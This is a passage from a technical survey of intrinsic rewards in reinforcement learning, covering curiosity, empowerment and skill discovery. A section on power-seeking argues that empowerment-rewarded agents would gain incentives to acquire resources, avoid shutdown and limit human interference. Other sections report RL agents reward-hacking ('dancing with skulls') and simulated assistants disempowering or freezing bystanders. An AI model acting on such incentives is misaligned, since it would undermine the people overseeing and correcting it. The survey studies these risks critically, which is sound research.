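Bhaskara and Wang start from a different quantity, the total reduction in error over every transition the agent has visited. Computing this at each step would require rerunning the model on the whole history. They show that without discounting, the total over a training run simplifies to a sum with one term per transition, which is the error when the agent visited it minus the error the finished model would make on it. A "critic" network estimates this final error from the errors left after each update, and the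 reward is the current error minus that estimate. For a deterministic transition, the final error is zero, so the reward is ordinary prediction error. For a coin toss, the reward is close to zero once the critic has learned how unpredictable the coin is.

Disagreement is a related measure that needs several world models, trained from different starting points. The reward is the variance of their predictions. If three models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is about 0.11. If more training brings their predictions to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the reward falls to about 0.007. Training and running several models takes more computation than using one.

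### The noisy television

Suppose a television on one wall of a maze shows a new random image at every step. Nothing the agent learns will help it predict the next image. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with experience. A good exploration reward should respond only to epistemic uncertainty.

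A count bonus fails completely if every image on the television is a new state, because every count is 1 and the agent earns the full bonus for as long as it watches. The failure is only partial if the images repeat. With 100 images, an agent that watches for 10,000 steps earns about 1,860, compared with about 200 for staring at a blank wall. If the agent counts only its own position in the maze, the television has no effect, but someone has to know in advance that position is what matters.

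If the forward model predicts raw pixels, its error on the television never goes away, because the best available prediction is the average image. ICM does better if the television runs by itself, because the image carries no information about the agent's actions and the embedding tends to leave it out. If the agent has a remote control, however, a change of image is evidence that it pressed the button. The embedding then keeps the image because it helps the inverse model, but the forward model still can't predict the next one. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) identifies this as the weakness that motivated RND. Burda, Pathak and colleagues had demonstrated it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), where adding such a television to a maze drastically slowed learning, although some of the agents eventually learned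 to reach the goal consistently.

RND removes the randomness from the prediction problem, since the target's output for each image is fixed. But each random image is new, so the predictor keeps making errors until it has learned to imitate the target on random images in general. An RND agent can therefore leave the television eventually, but it may waste a lot of time there first. Disagreement also fades, because all the models come to predict the same average image. Learning progress is zero on average if the agent measures it on fresh transitions, as LPM does.

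The problem also arises in environments without a television. Burda, Edwards and colleagues used "sticky actions" in their Atari experiments, so the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. For comparison with RND, they trained an agent on prediction error and kept everything else the same. On Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether its next step at the boundary would take it through, so the prediction error stayed high. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND.

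Hou and colleagues later tested how far noise reduces each method's exploration. They used MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They removed the usual rewards, divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins, and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The results below are averages over 5 runs.

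| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The ranking by relative drop matches the theory's prediction, but it doesn't show that LPM is the best choice. Without noise, LPM explored less than disagreement, and with noise, its lead over disagreement was smaller than the variation between its own runs. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states seen earlier in the same episode did slightly better than LPM, reaching about 1,276.

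RND is slow to escape noise in other tests too. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with SGCRL, an agent that learns to reach a single goal and receives no separate novelty bonus. In one room of a four-room maze, an extra part of the observation changed at random on every step. RND's success rate fell by about 11% from 90% without noise, and SGCRL's fell by about 8% from 98%. RND also spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room. It visited 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for SGCRL, but this high coverage is a symptom of the problem, because many of the states it visited differed only in the random part.

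*Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a similar result in a 3D maze with a noisy television. Only one of the intrinsic rewards tested outperformed the same learning algorithm with no bonus, with a score of 0.9 against 0.85. It combined RND with a memory that reduces the reward for familiar kinds of surprise.

In the most recent of these tests, Bhaskara and Wang built a grid world with learnable and purely random transitions side by side. Their reward produced a more accurate world model in less time than prediction error, exact visit counts or RND did. They judged the agents by model accuracy, which their reward is meant to improve, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would do better at a task. They also left out disagreement, because it needs more than one model. LPM, the surprise memory and the critic each did best in experiments run by the people who proposed them.

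### Dancing with skulls

An agent can also get stuck on real parts of its environment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues noticed that once the RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, which they called "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

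They suggest this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. An agent can stand on a safe ledge for thousands of steps but rarely survives long next to a skull. The predictor therefore gets few examples of these states, and its error on them stays high. In one recorded episode, the bonus spiked when the agent picked up objects, got past obstacles, narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life.

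A design choice may have made this worse. Burda, Edwards and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue past "game over", so the agent could still expect bonuses after dying. They argued that an agent without that expectation would be too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a secret room. The change did help the agent explore more rooms, but it also means that, in terms of the bonus, an agent that dies beside a skull loses only the time it takes to get back to somewhere novel. They kept the game's own reward episodic, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

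The behaviour looks like reckless play, but it earns the agent the bonus. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes et al., 2025) classes it as reward hacking, where the agent pursues the added reward at the expense of the game. Noise-resistant rewards wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because the agent can learn something about how a skull moves. A reward for learning progress would fade once the agent's model could predict the skull's movements, but that could take a long time if the agent dies too often to collect much data.

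### Bonuses that fade, and frontiers that get lost

Most of these rewards fade with experience, which lets the agent move on, but they can fade too early. Suppose a ledge leads to an unexplored part of the level, but the jump from it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. By the thousandth attempt, a count bonus for the ledge is down to 0.03, and the agent may have stopped going there. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note that the policy has to exploit these rewards before they fade, because they lead it to new states nearby.

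Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues responded to this problem in 2020 with an agent called Never Give Up. It keeps a memory of the current episode only and rewards states that are far, in an embedding trained with an inverse model, from those already in the memory. The memory starts empty in each new episode, so the ledge becomes novel again. The agent multiplies this episodic reward by a factor based on RND:

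$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\},$$

where α is above 1 if RND's error is higher than its running average. If the episodic reward is 0.4 and α is 2, the agent earns 0.8. When the place has become familiar and α has dropped to 1 or below, it still earns 0.4. An episodic memory should also discourage dancing with skulls, because the second jump over the skull looks much like the first.

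This assumes that exploring the same places again in every episode is useful. Kayal and colleagues summarise two earlier comparisons of episodic and lifelong bonuses. One found that episodic bonuses mattered more in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles whose layouts change between episodes. The other found that episodic bonuses worked better when the levels had little in common, and lifelong bonuses when they shared more structure. The method also assumes a sensible measure of distance. If random images are all far apart by that measure, the television earns the agent a bonus again in every episode, because the memory starts empty. And because the bonus never disappears, it can keep distracting the agent from the task. Never Give Up therefore learns a family of policies with different values of β, including one with β = 0.

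Hou and colleagues tried to reproduce Never Give Up on Montezuma's Revenge, and their version earned no points in 50 million steps. This is weak evidence against the method, since they had no official code and stopped early because of the training time. Most of the original RND experiments lasted nearly 2 billion frames.

Detachment is a different failure, in which the agent fails to return to a frontier it has already found. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores 300 steps down the left one, using up the bonus as it goes, then spends a long time in the right one. The unexplored cells at the end of the left corridor still carry the full bonus, but almost none remains along the way. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that lies 300 steps away is worth about 0.05 at the start, the same as one more visit to a neighbouring cell that the agent has already visited 400 times. The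 agent may also have forgotten how to follow the left corridor while its network trained on the right one. Random exploration makes returning harder still, because an agent that takes a random action on just 1% of steps completes a 300-step route without one only about 5% of the time.

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, who named the problem, proposed Go-Explore to solve it in 2019. The agent keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with a saved copy of the simulator's state for each. It picks a promising entry, restores that state, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new places to the archive. Restoring a state returns the agent to that place directly, so it doesn't need a bonus to lead it back. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a policy to follow that route reliably, starting near the end and working backwards, as Salimans and Chen did with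 their human demonstration.

Go-Explore's first version needs a simulator that can return to any saved state, which isn't possible for a physical robot or an agent working with other people. Ecoffet and colleagues later trained a policy to travel back to places in the archive. This removes the need for saved states but makes exploration depend on a worker that can reliably reach distant subgoals. Both versions also need a good rule for deciding when two screens show the same place. On Atari, the original method shrank each screen to a tiny, coarse image. If the rule is too fine, a noisy television fills the archive with duplicates of the same place. The agent may discard an important state if the rule is too coarse.

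### How much curiosity helps

Burda, Pathak and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including the Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. Many of the agents still improved their game scores, probably because in many games an agent has to survive and advance to see anything new. A simulated robot learned something like juggling. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, they learned to keep rallies going rather than to win. The researchers also compared ways of summarising the screen. A fixed random network did surprisingly well, although learned features seemed to generalise better.

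On Montezuma's Revenge, an RND agent with no access to the score found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. When it also received the score, the agent averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without the bonus. Human players average 4,753, and RND was the first method to beat that without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once.

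Burda, Edwards and colleagues compared RND with PPO on six Atari games known to be hard to explore, and the gain depended heavily on the game. RND also scored far more than PPO on Venture (1,859 against 0) and Private Eye (8,666 against 105). But it was only modestly ahead on Gravitar and about level on Solaris, and neither agent scored any points on Pitfall!. Results on Montezuma's Revenge varied a lot between runs, because they depend so much on choices such as whether to leave the first room by the left or the right.

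Burda, Edwards and colleagues concluded that RND handles "local" exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long period. The level they describe has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last two doors block the way to the final room, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus didn't give the agent enough incentive to do this, and it stumbled on the strategy only rarely.

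Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested whether the bonuses help across Atari as a whole, in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They compared pseudo-counts, ICM, RND and Noisy Networks, which explore by adding random noise to a network's weights. According to Kayal and colleagues' summary, none of them outperformed ε-greedy exploration. A method can still make a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge, because one game has little effect on the overall result for a large collection, but success on that game was poor evidence of a general improvement in exploration.

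Kayal and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in MiniGrid. They trained PPO alone and with different intrinsic rewards, using five runs of 40 million frames for each, and recorded when the agent first reached the goal. In one condition the agent saw a 7×7 grid of codes for the objects around it, and in the other it saw the same view as an image. The count bonus used exact counts for the grids of codes and SimHash for the images.

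| Task | Agent's view | PPO alone | With count bonus | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 16×16 | codes | 1,242,000 | 496,000 | 1,089,000 |
| FourRooms | codes | 25,000 | 15,000 | 89,000 |
| RedBlueDoors | codes | 13,000 | 13,000 | 38,000 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | images | 31,000 | 93,000 | 445,000 |

*Average frames before the first reward.*

DoorKey is the closest of these to a long task, because the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and then reach the goal. In the large version with object codes, counting visits more than halved the average time to the first reward, although the standard deviation across runs was larger than that average. The count bonus also gave the highest final return, followed by ICM, while PPO alone struggled to solve the task. On the easier tasks, a bonus made little difference or caused a delay.

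With images, both bonuses delayed the first reward in DoorKey, and neither agent learned the task well. Kayal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting useful features from pixels, since SimHash groups images crudely and ICM has to learn its embedding while the agent explores. The settings may also have contributed, because the researchers reused the values of β from the object-code experiments.

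## Empowerment: rewards for control over the future

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, so unlike a curiosity bonus, which depends on what the agent has already experienced, it doesn't fade as the world becomes familiar. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summed up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), they proposed empowerment as a reward for any agent with sensors and actions, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new reward for every task.

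### Counting possible futures

Suppose an agent picks a sequence of $n$ actions, carries it out and observes the state it ends up in. Its $n$-step empowerment is the most information that this final state can carry about the sequence it picked:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s),$$

where $A^n$ is the sequence and $p(a^n)$ is the probability of picking each one. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of a channel, with the actions as the message and the final state as the signal that arrives. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of zero.

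For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move in four directions or stay where it is. On open floor, the five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the agent chose all five actions equally often in the corner, it would stay put 60% of the time, and the mutual information between its action and the resulting cell would be only 1.37 bits. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, which the agent reaches when the three outcomes are equally likely. It therefore measures what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does there.

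In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in exactly $n$ steps, so each additional bit requires twice as many states. On an unbounded grid, that number is $2n^2 + 2n + 1$, which gives 13 cells for two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 for five (5.93 bits).

The agent's sensors determine which outcomes it can distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. A fixed box lowered empowerment nearby because it blocked some paths. A box the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could control the box's final position as well as its own. When they removed the pushable box from the agent's sensors, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere.

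A designer can use empowerment to drive behaviour by giving the agent $\mathcal{E}_n(s)$ as a reward for each state it visits. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. The agent can't raise it by following a better policy in the same state, only by moving to a state where it is higher. The horizon $n$ strongly affects where the agent goes. With $n = 1$, a corridor offers only three outcomes (forward, back and stay), so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment would not leave an open room through a corridor, even one that leads to a much larger hall.

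### Estimating empowerment

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every final state under every action sequence. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion sequences of 20. There may also be too many states, since a 20×20 black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible values. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to enumerate every action sequence and every final state, and the agent usually doesn't know the probabilities.

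Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact quantity with a lower bound that an agent can estimate from experience. The mutual information here is $H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$, and only the second term depends on the unknown dynamics. Mohamed and Rezende trained a neural network $q$, called a decoder, to guess the sequence from the first and last states. An imperfect decoder can only make the actions look harder to recover than they are, so

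$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid s, s')\right].$$

Suppose two equally likely actions always lead to two different states, so the true empowerment is 1 bit. An untrained decoder that gives each action a probability of 0.5 yields an estimate of 1 − 1 = 0. Once it gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the estimate rises to 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits. A state's empowerment can therefore be underestimated because the decoder has had too little training on that state. In the full algorithm, training alternates between the decoder and the distribution of action sequences, and another network learns to output a state's empowerment directly.

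Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates of empowerment against exact values on grids with at most 400 states. The estimated and exact maps matched, with empowerment highest in the middle of a single room, or near the doors when there were two rooms. They then tried environments too large for an exact calculation, using a horizon of five steps and no extrinsic reward. An agent in a maze built a wall to stop a flow of lava, and another learned to escape a predator. In a pair of rooms with a locked door between them, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. These behaviours came from a formula with no term for lava, predators or keys, although the environments were very simple.

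Their action sequences were "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. This can understate the agent's control. Suppose one of two buttons, chosen at random each time, turns on a lamp, and a cue shows which one. If the outcome is only the state of the lamp, a button press chosen in advance carries no information about it. An agent that looks at the cue first can turn the lamp on or leave it off, which is worth 1 bit. Closed-loop empowerment measures the choice between policies that can respond to observations. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that it can never be smaller than the open-loop value, since every fixed sequence is also a policy.

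### Hierarchical Empowerment

Even closed-loop skills are hard to learn over long horizons, and a learned decoder makes this worse early in training. If all the skills end near the starting point, the decoder can't tell them apart, so they earn similar rewards and the agent has little incentive to separate them. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (Levy et al., 2023) dealt with both problems by treating each skill as a subgoal, as in a manager-worker hierarchy.

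They replaced the learned decoder with a fixed bell curve around the state where the skill ends. The agent picks a goal $g$ from a box-shaped region of possible goals and tries to reach it within $n$ steps. The quantity it maximizes is

$$H(G \mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{N}(g;\, s_n, \sigma^2)\right].$$

The first term grows with the size of the box, and the second falls as the squared distance between the goal and the final state increases, so the worker has an incentive to aim at its goal even if many skills still overlap. With σ = 0.4, missing by 0.4 lowers the second term by 0.5 nats, and missing by 0.8 lowers it by 2. Doubling the width of the box adds 0.69 nats to the first term, so it is worthwhile only if the second term falls by less than that on average. Training alternates between the worker, which practises goals in and near the box, and the box, which expands or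 moves to match what the worker can reach.

To lengthen the horizon, Levy and colleagues stacked several of these levels. Each level's actions are the goals of the level below, and only the lowest level controls the robot's joints. If the lowest level has 20 steps to reach a goal and the two above it can each set 10 goals in a row, the top level covers 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 steps. However, no policy has to learn a sequence of more than 20 decisions.

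They tested this on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half cheetah". The agents first learned skills with no extrinsic reward, then learned to use them to reach random target positions. In the smallest open areas, agents with a single level of skills reached the targets, while three earlier skill-discovery methods (DIAYN, DADS and HIDIO) failed. In larger areas, adding a level improved the results, often by a lot. In the largest area, 800×800 units, an agent with three levels of skills did better than one with two. This is a good test of hierarchy because the skills of both agents covered up to 2,000 steps. The most distant targets took more than 13 minutes of movement to reach.

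In published results, DIAYN's skills covered a 4×4 area and DADS's partly covered 30×30. An 800×800 area is 40,000 times as large as DIAYN's, but if each unit square counts as one outcome, empowerment rises only from 4 bits to 19.3. Because of this, the incentive to expand the box weakened as the box grew, and Levy and colleagues had to change how the network set its size.

The method needs a model of the environment's dynamics, and the designer has to choose which variables make up a goal, here the position of the robot's torso. The box is a more serious limitation. In an H-shaped maze, the agent never learned skills that went beyond the hallway where it started, because a box large enough to include the side hallways would also have included unreachable space behind the walls. This matters because many long tasks involve walls. Hierarchy can extend empowerment over long distances in open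 space, but not yet in the mazes where Director succeeded.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate policies. One learns skills that lead to distinguishable outcomes, which gives a lower bound on the empowerment of each starting state. The other receives that estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which many skills work. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. These are more complex behaviours than Mohamed and Rezende observed, but Ji and colleagues had to choose carefully which outcomes counted.

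### Noise, pictures and one-way doors

Empowerment handles the noisy television better than most curiosity rewards. If the screen changes at random whatever the agent does, the agent's actions carry no information about the pictures, so it gets no reward from them. A remote control that brings up a new random picture adds at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent controls only whether the picture changes. Noise can also lower empowerment by making the results of actions harder to predict, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

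If the television is replaced with a panel on which the agent can choose any of 1,000 pictures, the choice alone gives the agent log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of empowerment in a single step. On open floor, it would need a horizon of 22 steps to have as many outcomes available. Even if the pictures have nothing to do with the task, the agent earns this reward just for standing beside the panel, because empowerment rewards being able to press the buttons, whether or not the agent presses them. A novelty bonus would fade after the agent had seen the pictures a few times, but empowerment would stay at about 10 bits.

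A companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), already described this kind of case. In a world without light, selection for empowerment would eliminate eyes unless the creature could also produce a flash that its own eyes could see. Selection would then keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) likewise describes a system that seeks the most controllable relations "whether or not those outcomes are rewarding".

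A designer can leave the panel out of the state used to compute empowerment. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues similarly counted only changes to the agent's inventory. Otherwise, the agent could have earned reward for controlling its health precisely, including by learning to make itself less healthy. Restricting the state works, but someone has to know which variables matter, and the inventory is a very informative choice in a game about gathering resources. Mohamed and Rezende presented their agent's ability to work from images, without hand-chosen variables, as an advantage, but an agent that counts everything on the screen will also count the pictures on the panel.

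An empowerment bonus can discourage irreversible actions that the task requires. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left in a hall where it can reach 16 states, giving it 4 bits of empowerment per step. The task gives a reward of 1 for going through a one-way door into a small chamber, where the agent can reach only 2 states and has 1 bit of empowerment per step. With a bonus coefficient β of 0.01 and no discounting, staying in the hall earns 100 × 4 × 0.01 = 4. Going through the door straight away earns the task reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1, for a total of 2. Staying in the hall and never completing the task earns more than going through straight away unless β is below about 0.0033. If the episode ends on success, the bonus ends too, so completing the task earns even less.

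The same preference explains why the agents stopped the lava and fled the predator. Klyubin and colleagues noted that a dead agent has zero empowerment, because all its actions have the same effect. The reward therefore encourages the agent to avoid accidents that would limit its options, but it also penalizes deliberate choices that limit them, such as spending a limited resource or finishing a job.

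### The power-seeking argument

Some researchers worry that an agent rewarded for control would try to gain power over people. The argument has four premises:

1. Training produces an agent that acts to increase its reward.
2. Empowerment is higher in states from which the agent can reliably bring about more distinguishable outcomes.
3. In the real world, money, tools and access to other systems increase the number of such outcomes, and being switched off reduces it to one.
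4. People can block or undo what the agent does, which weakens the link between its actions and their results.

If all four hold, the agent has an incentive to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and limit people's ability to interfere, even if nobody intended to reward any of this.

The claim about reliable outcomes is true by definition. Klyubin and colleagues more or less assumed the claim about resources. Their examples of empowerment included the pursuit of money and status, and they recommended "more power, money and control" to anyone unsure what to do. The claim about interference has support from information theory. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models several empowerment-seeking agents as an interference channel, a system in which one sender's signal disturbs another's.

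The strength of the incentive depends on the agent's horizon, what it senses and how much power it already has. An agent with a five-step horizon that senses only its own position gains no empowerment from money. Because the measure is logarithmic, going from a million outcomes to two million adds one bit, the same as going from one outcome to two, so the incentive to accumulate weakens as the agent becomes more powerful. The incentive to avoid being switched off doesn't weaken, because an agent that is switched off loses all its empowerment. The first premise may also fail, since a trained agent may not pursue its reward consistently outside the situations it trained on. So far, the behaviour that fits the argument comes from simulations where the agent had no human overseer to resist.

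A better-known argument holds that agents with ordinary goals would also tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the POWER of a state roughly as the average return an optimal agent could get from that state, across a distribution of reward functions. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Being switched off often removes options, so for most goals in these environments, the best policy avoids it.

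The theorems are about optimal policies, but real agents learn imperfect ones. "Most reward functions" also refers to the set of all possible rewards, and designers don't choose from that set at random. The results also don't show that the state with more POWER is always the better one to go to, since a state with many options can be a detour for an agent with a specific goal. Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that in this example the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

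This counterexample is less reassuring about an agent rewarded for empowerment. An agent with an ordinary goal can skip the detour, but a bonus for having more options would reward it for taking the detour. An empowerment reward measures control, so the formal results aren't needed to show that it favours control. They are relevant to whether removing that reward would remove the incentive, and they suggest that it often wouldn't.

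### Rewarding a machine for someone else's empowerment

One response is to reward a machine for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *AvE* for cases where an assistant doesn't know what the person wants. The assistant could guess the goal, but it may guess wrong, especially if its model of human behaviour is poor. Opening doors so that the person can go to more places, for example, may help whatever the goal is. Du and colleagues tested their method in simulation and with real users. It did not outperform an assistant that was told the goal, so it is most useful when goals are hard to infer.

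Empowerment takes a lot of computation, so they used a proxy that takes less. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes the proxy as based on the variance of the final states a random policy reaches. Higher variance doesn't always mean higher empowerment. If a person can reach only the two ends of a street, at −10 and +10, the variance is 100 but the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all 21 whole-numbered positions from −10 to +10, the empowerment rises to 4.39 bits but the variance falls to about 37. An assistant that maximized variance would therefore prefer to close off the middle of the street.

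In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead used effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's actual actions and later states. This measure doesn't maximize over all possible ways of acting, so it gives weight to the outcomes the person tends to pursue. They report that assistants trained this way helped simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked and in harder versions of Du and colleagues' grid world. But mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, so a person who always does the same thing in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero there, even if that action is exactly what they want to do.

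*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to writing assistance. Its algorithm trains a language model to fill in words that a second language model can easily predict, leaving the less predictable parts to the person. Writing predictable words involves little choice, so under some assumptions, it would have given the person little empowerment.

The picture panel problem also arises when an assistant tries to increase a person's empowerment. The assistant could add about 10 bits by giving the person a remote control for 1,000 useless pictures. It could also increase empowerment by adding options that the person doesn't know about or can't work out how to use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people achieve their goals, and how to weigh one person's control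 against another's.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how assisting a user affects a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a 5×5 grid containing boxes, walls, an assistant, the user and the bystander. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere when reached. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues measured whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

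| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

*Share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.*

The bystander lost control in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there and the assistant got no reward for clearing the way out.

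These results are stronger evidence against helping only one person than against using empowerment to do it. The empowerment objective had the lower rate in every row, although the difference was significant only when the assistant could move any box. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which may have reduced its incentive to interfere. The rates also don't measure severity, because the formal definition counts any decrease. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would therefore score about 50%.

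Yang and colleagues also tested rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and there is no neutral way to weight each person's empowerment. The 2025 and 2026 proposals for measuring human power try to solve this by aggregating power fairly across everyone affected. The 2026 proposal relies on a model of how people behave to account for their goals and limited reasoning, even though empowerment originally appealed because an assistant could help without knowing what people wanted.

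## Skill diversity: rewards for behaviour that can be told apart

In empowerment, a sequence of actions is the message and the resulting state is the signal that carries it. Researchers adapted this to discover skills by replacing the sequence with a short label. The agent draws a label $z$, for example a number from 1 to 50, feeds it into its policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ and keeps it for many steps, so each label stands for one skill. The agent earns a high reward if an observer who saw only the states it visited could work out which label it had drawn.

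### From mutual information to a reward

The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018). It maximizes the mutual information between the label and the states the agent visits:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S).$$

The first term is highest if the agent draws all the labels equally often. The second is lowest if every state reveals the label. Written as averages over the labels drawn and the states visited, this becomes

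$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z)\right].$$

The designer chooses $p(z)$, but the agent can't calculate $p(z \mid s)$, because that would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. It therefore trains a network $q(z \mid s)$, called the discriminator, to guess the label from the state. On average, the discriminator can't give the correct label a higher log-probability than the true $p(z \mid s)$ does, so

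$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right].$$

The two sides become equal when the discriminator is perfect. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder for empowerment relies on the same inequality. Since the agent can compute the quantity in brackets at every step, DIAYN uses it as the reward:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z).$$

With 50 equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.02. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 1, the reward is log 50, or 3.91 nats. The reward falls to 0 if that probability is 0.02, the same as for every other label, and to about −3.0 if it is 0.001. The policy and the discriminator improve together, because skills that lead to different states are easier to identify, and a better discriminator gives the policy a clearer signal.

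DIAYN also rewards random actions within each skill by adding the entropy $H(A \mid S, Z)$ to the objective. Eysenbach and colleagues argued that this pushes the skills apart, because an agent that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will often enter them, making its own skill harder to identify.

### What the discriminator sees

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), which Karol Gregor and colleagues introduced in 2016, came before DIAYN. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, set out the two rewards side by side. VIC's discriminator sees the states where the skill started and finished, and the agent earns its reward only at the end:

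$$r_{\text{VIC}} = \log q(z \mid s_0, s_T) - \log p(z \mid s_0).$$

VIC also learns how often to draw each label, which brings it closer to true empowerment, where the agent maximizes over the distribution of messages. DIAYN keeps the distribution uniform. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning it tends to leave the agent with only a few skills, because skills that are already easy to identify are drawn more often and so get more practice.

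DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills), which Archit Sharma and colleagues published in 2019, works in the other direction. Instead of guessing the label from the state, a model predicts the next state from the current state and the label. The reward compares the prediction for the active skill with the average prediction for $L$ labels drawn at random:

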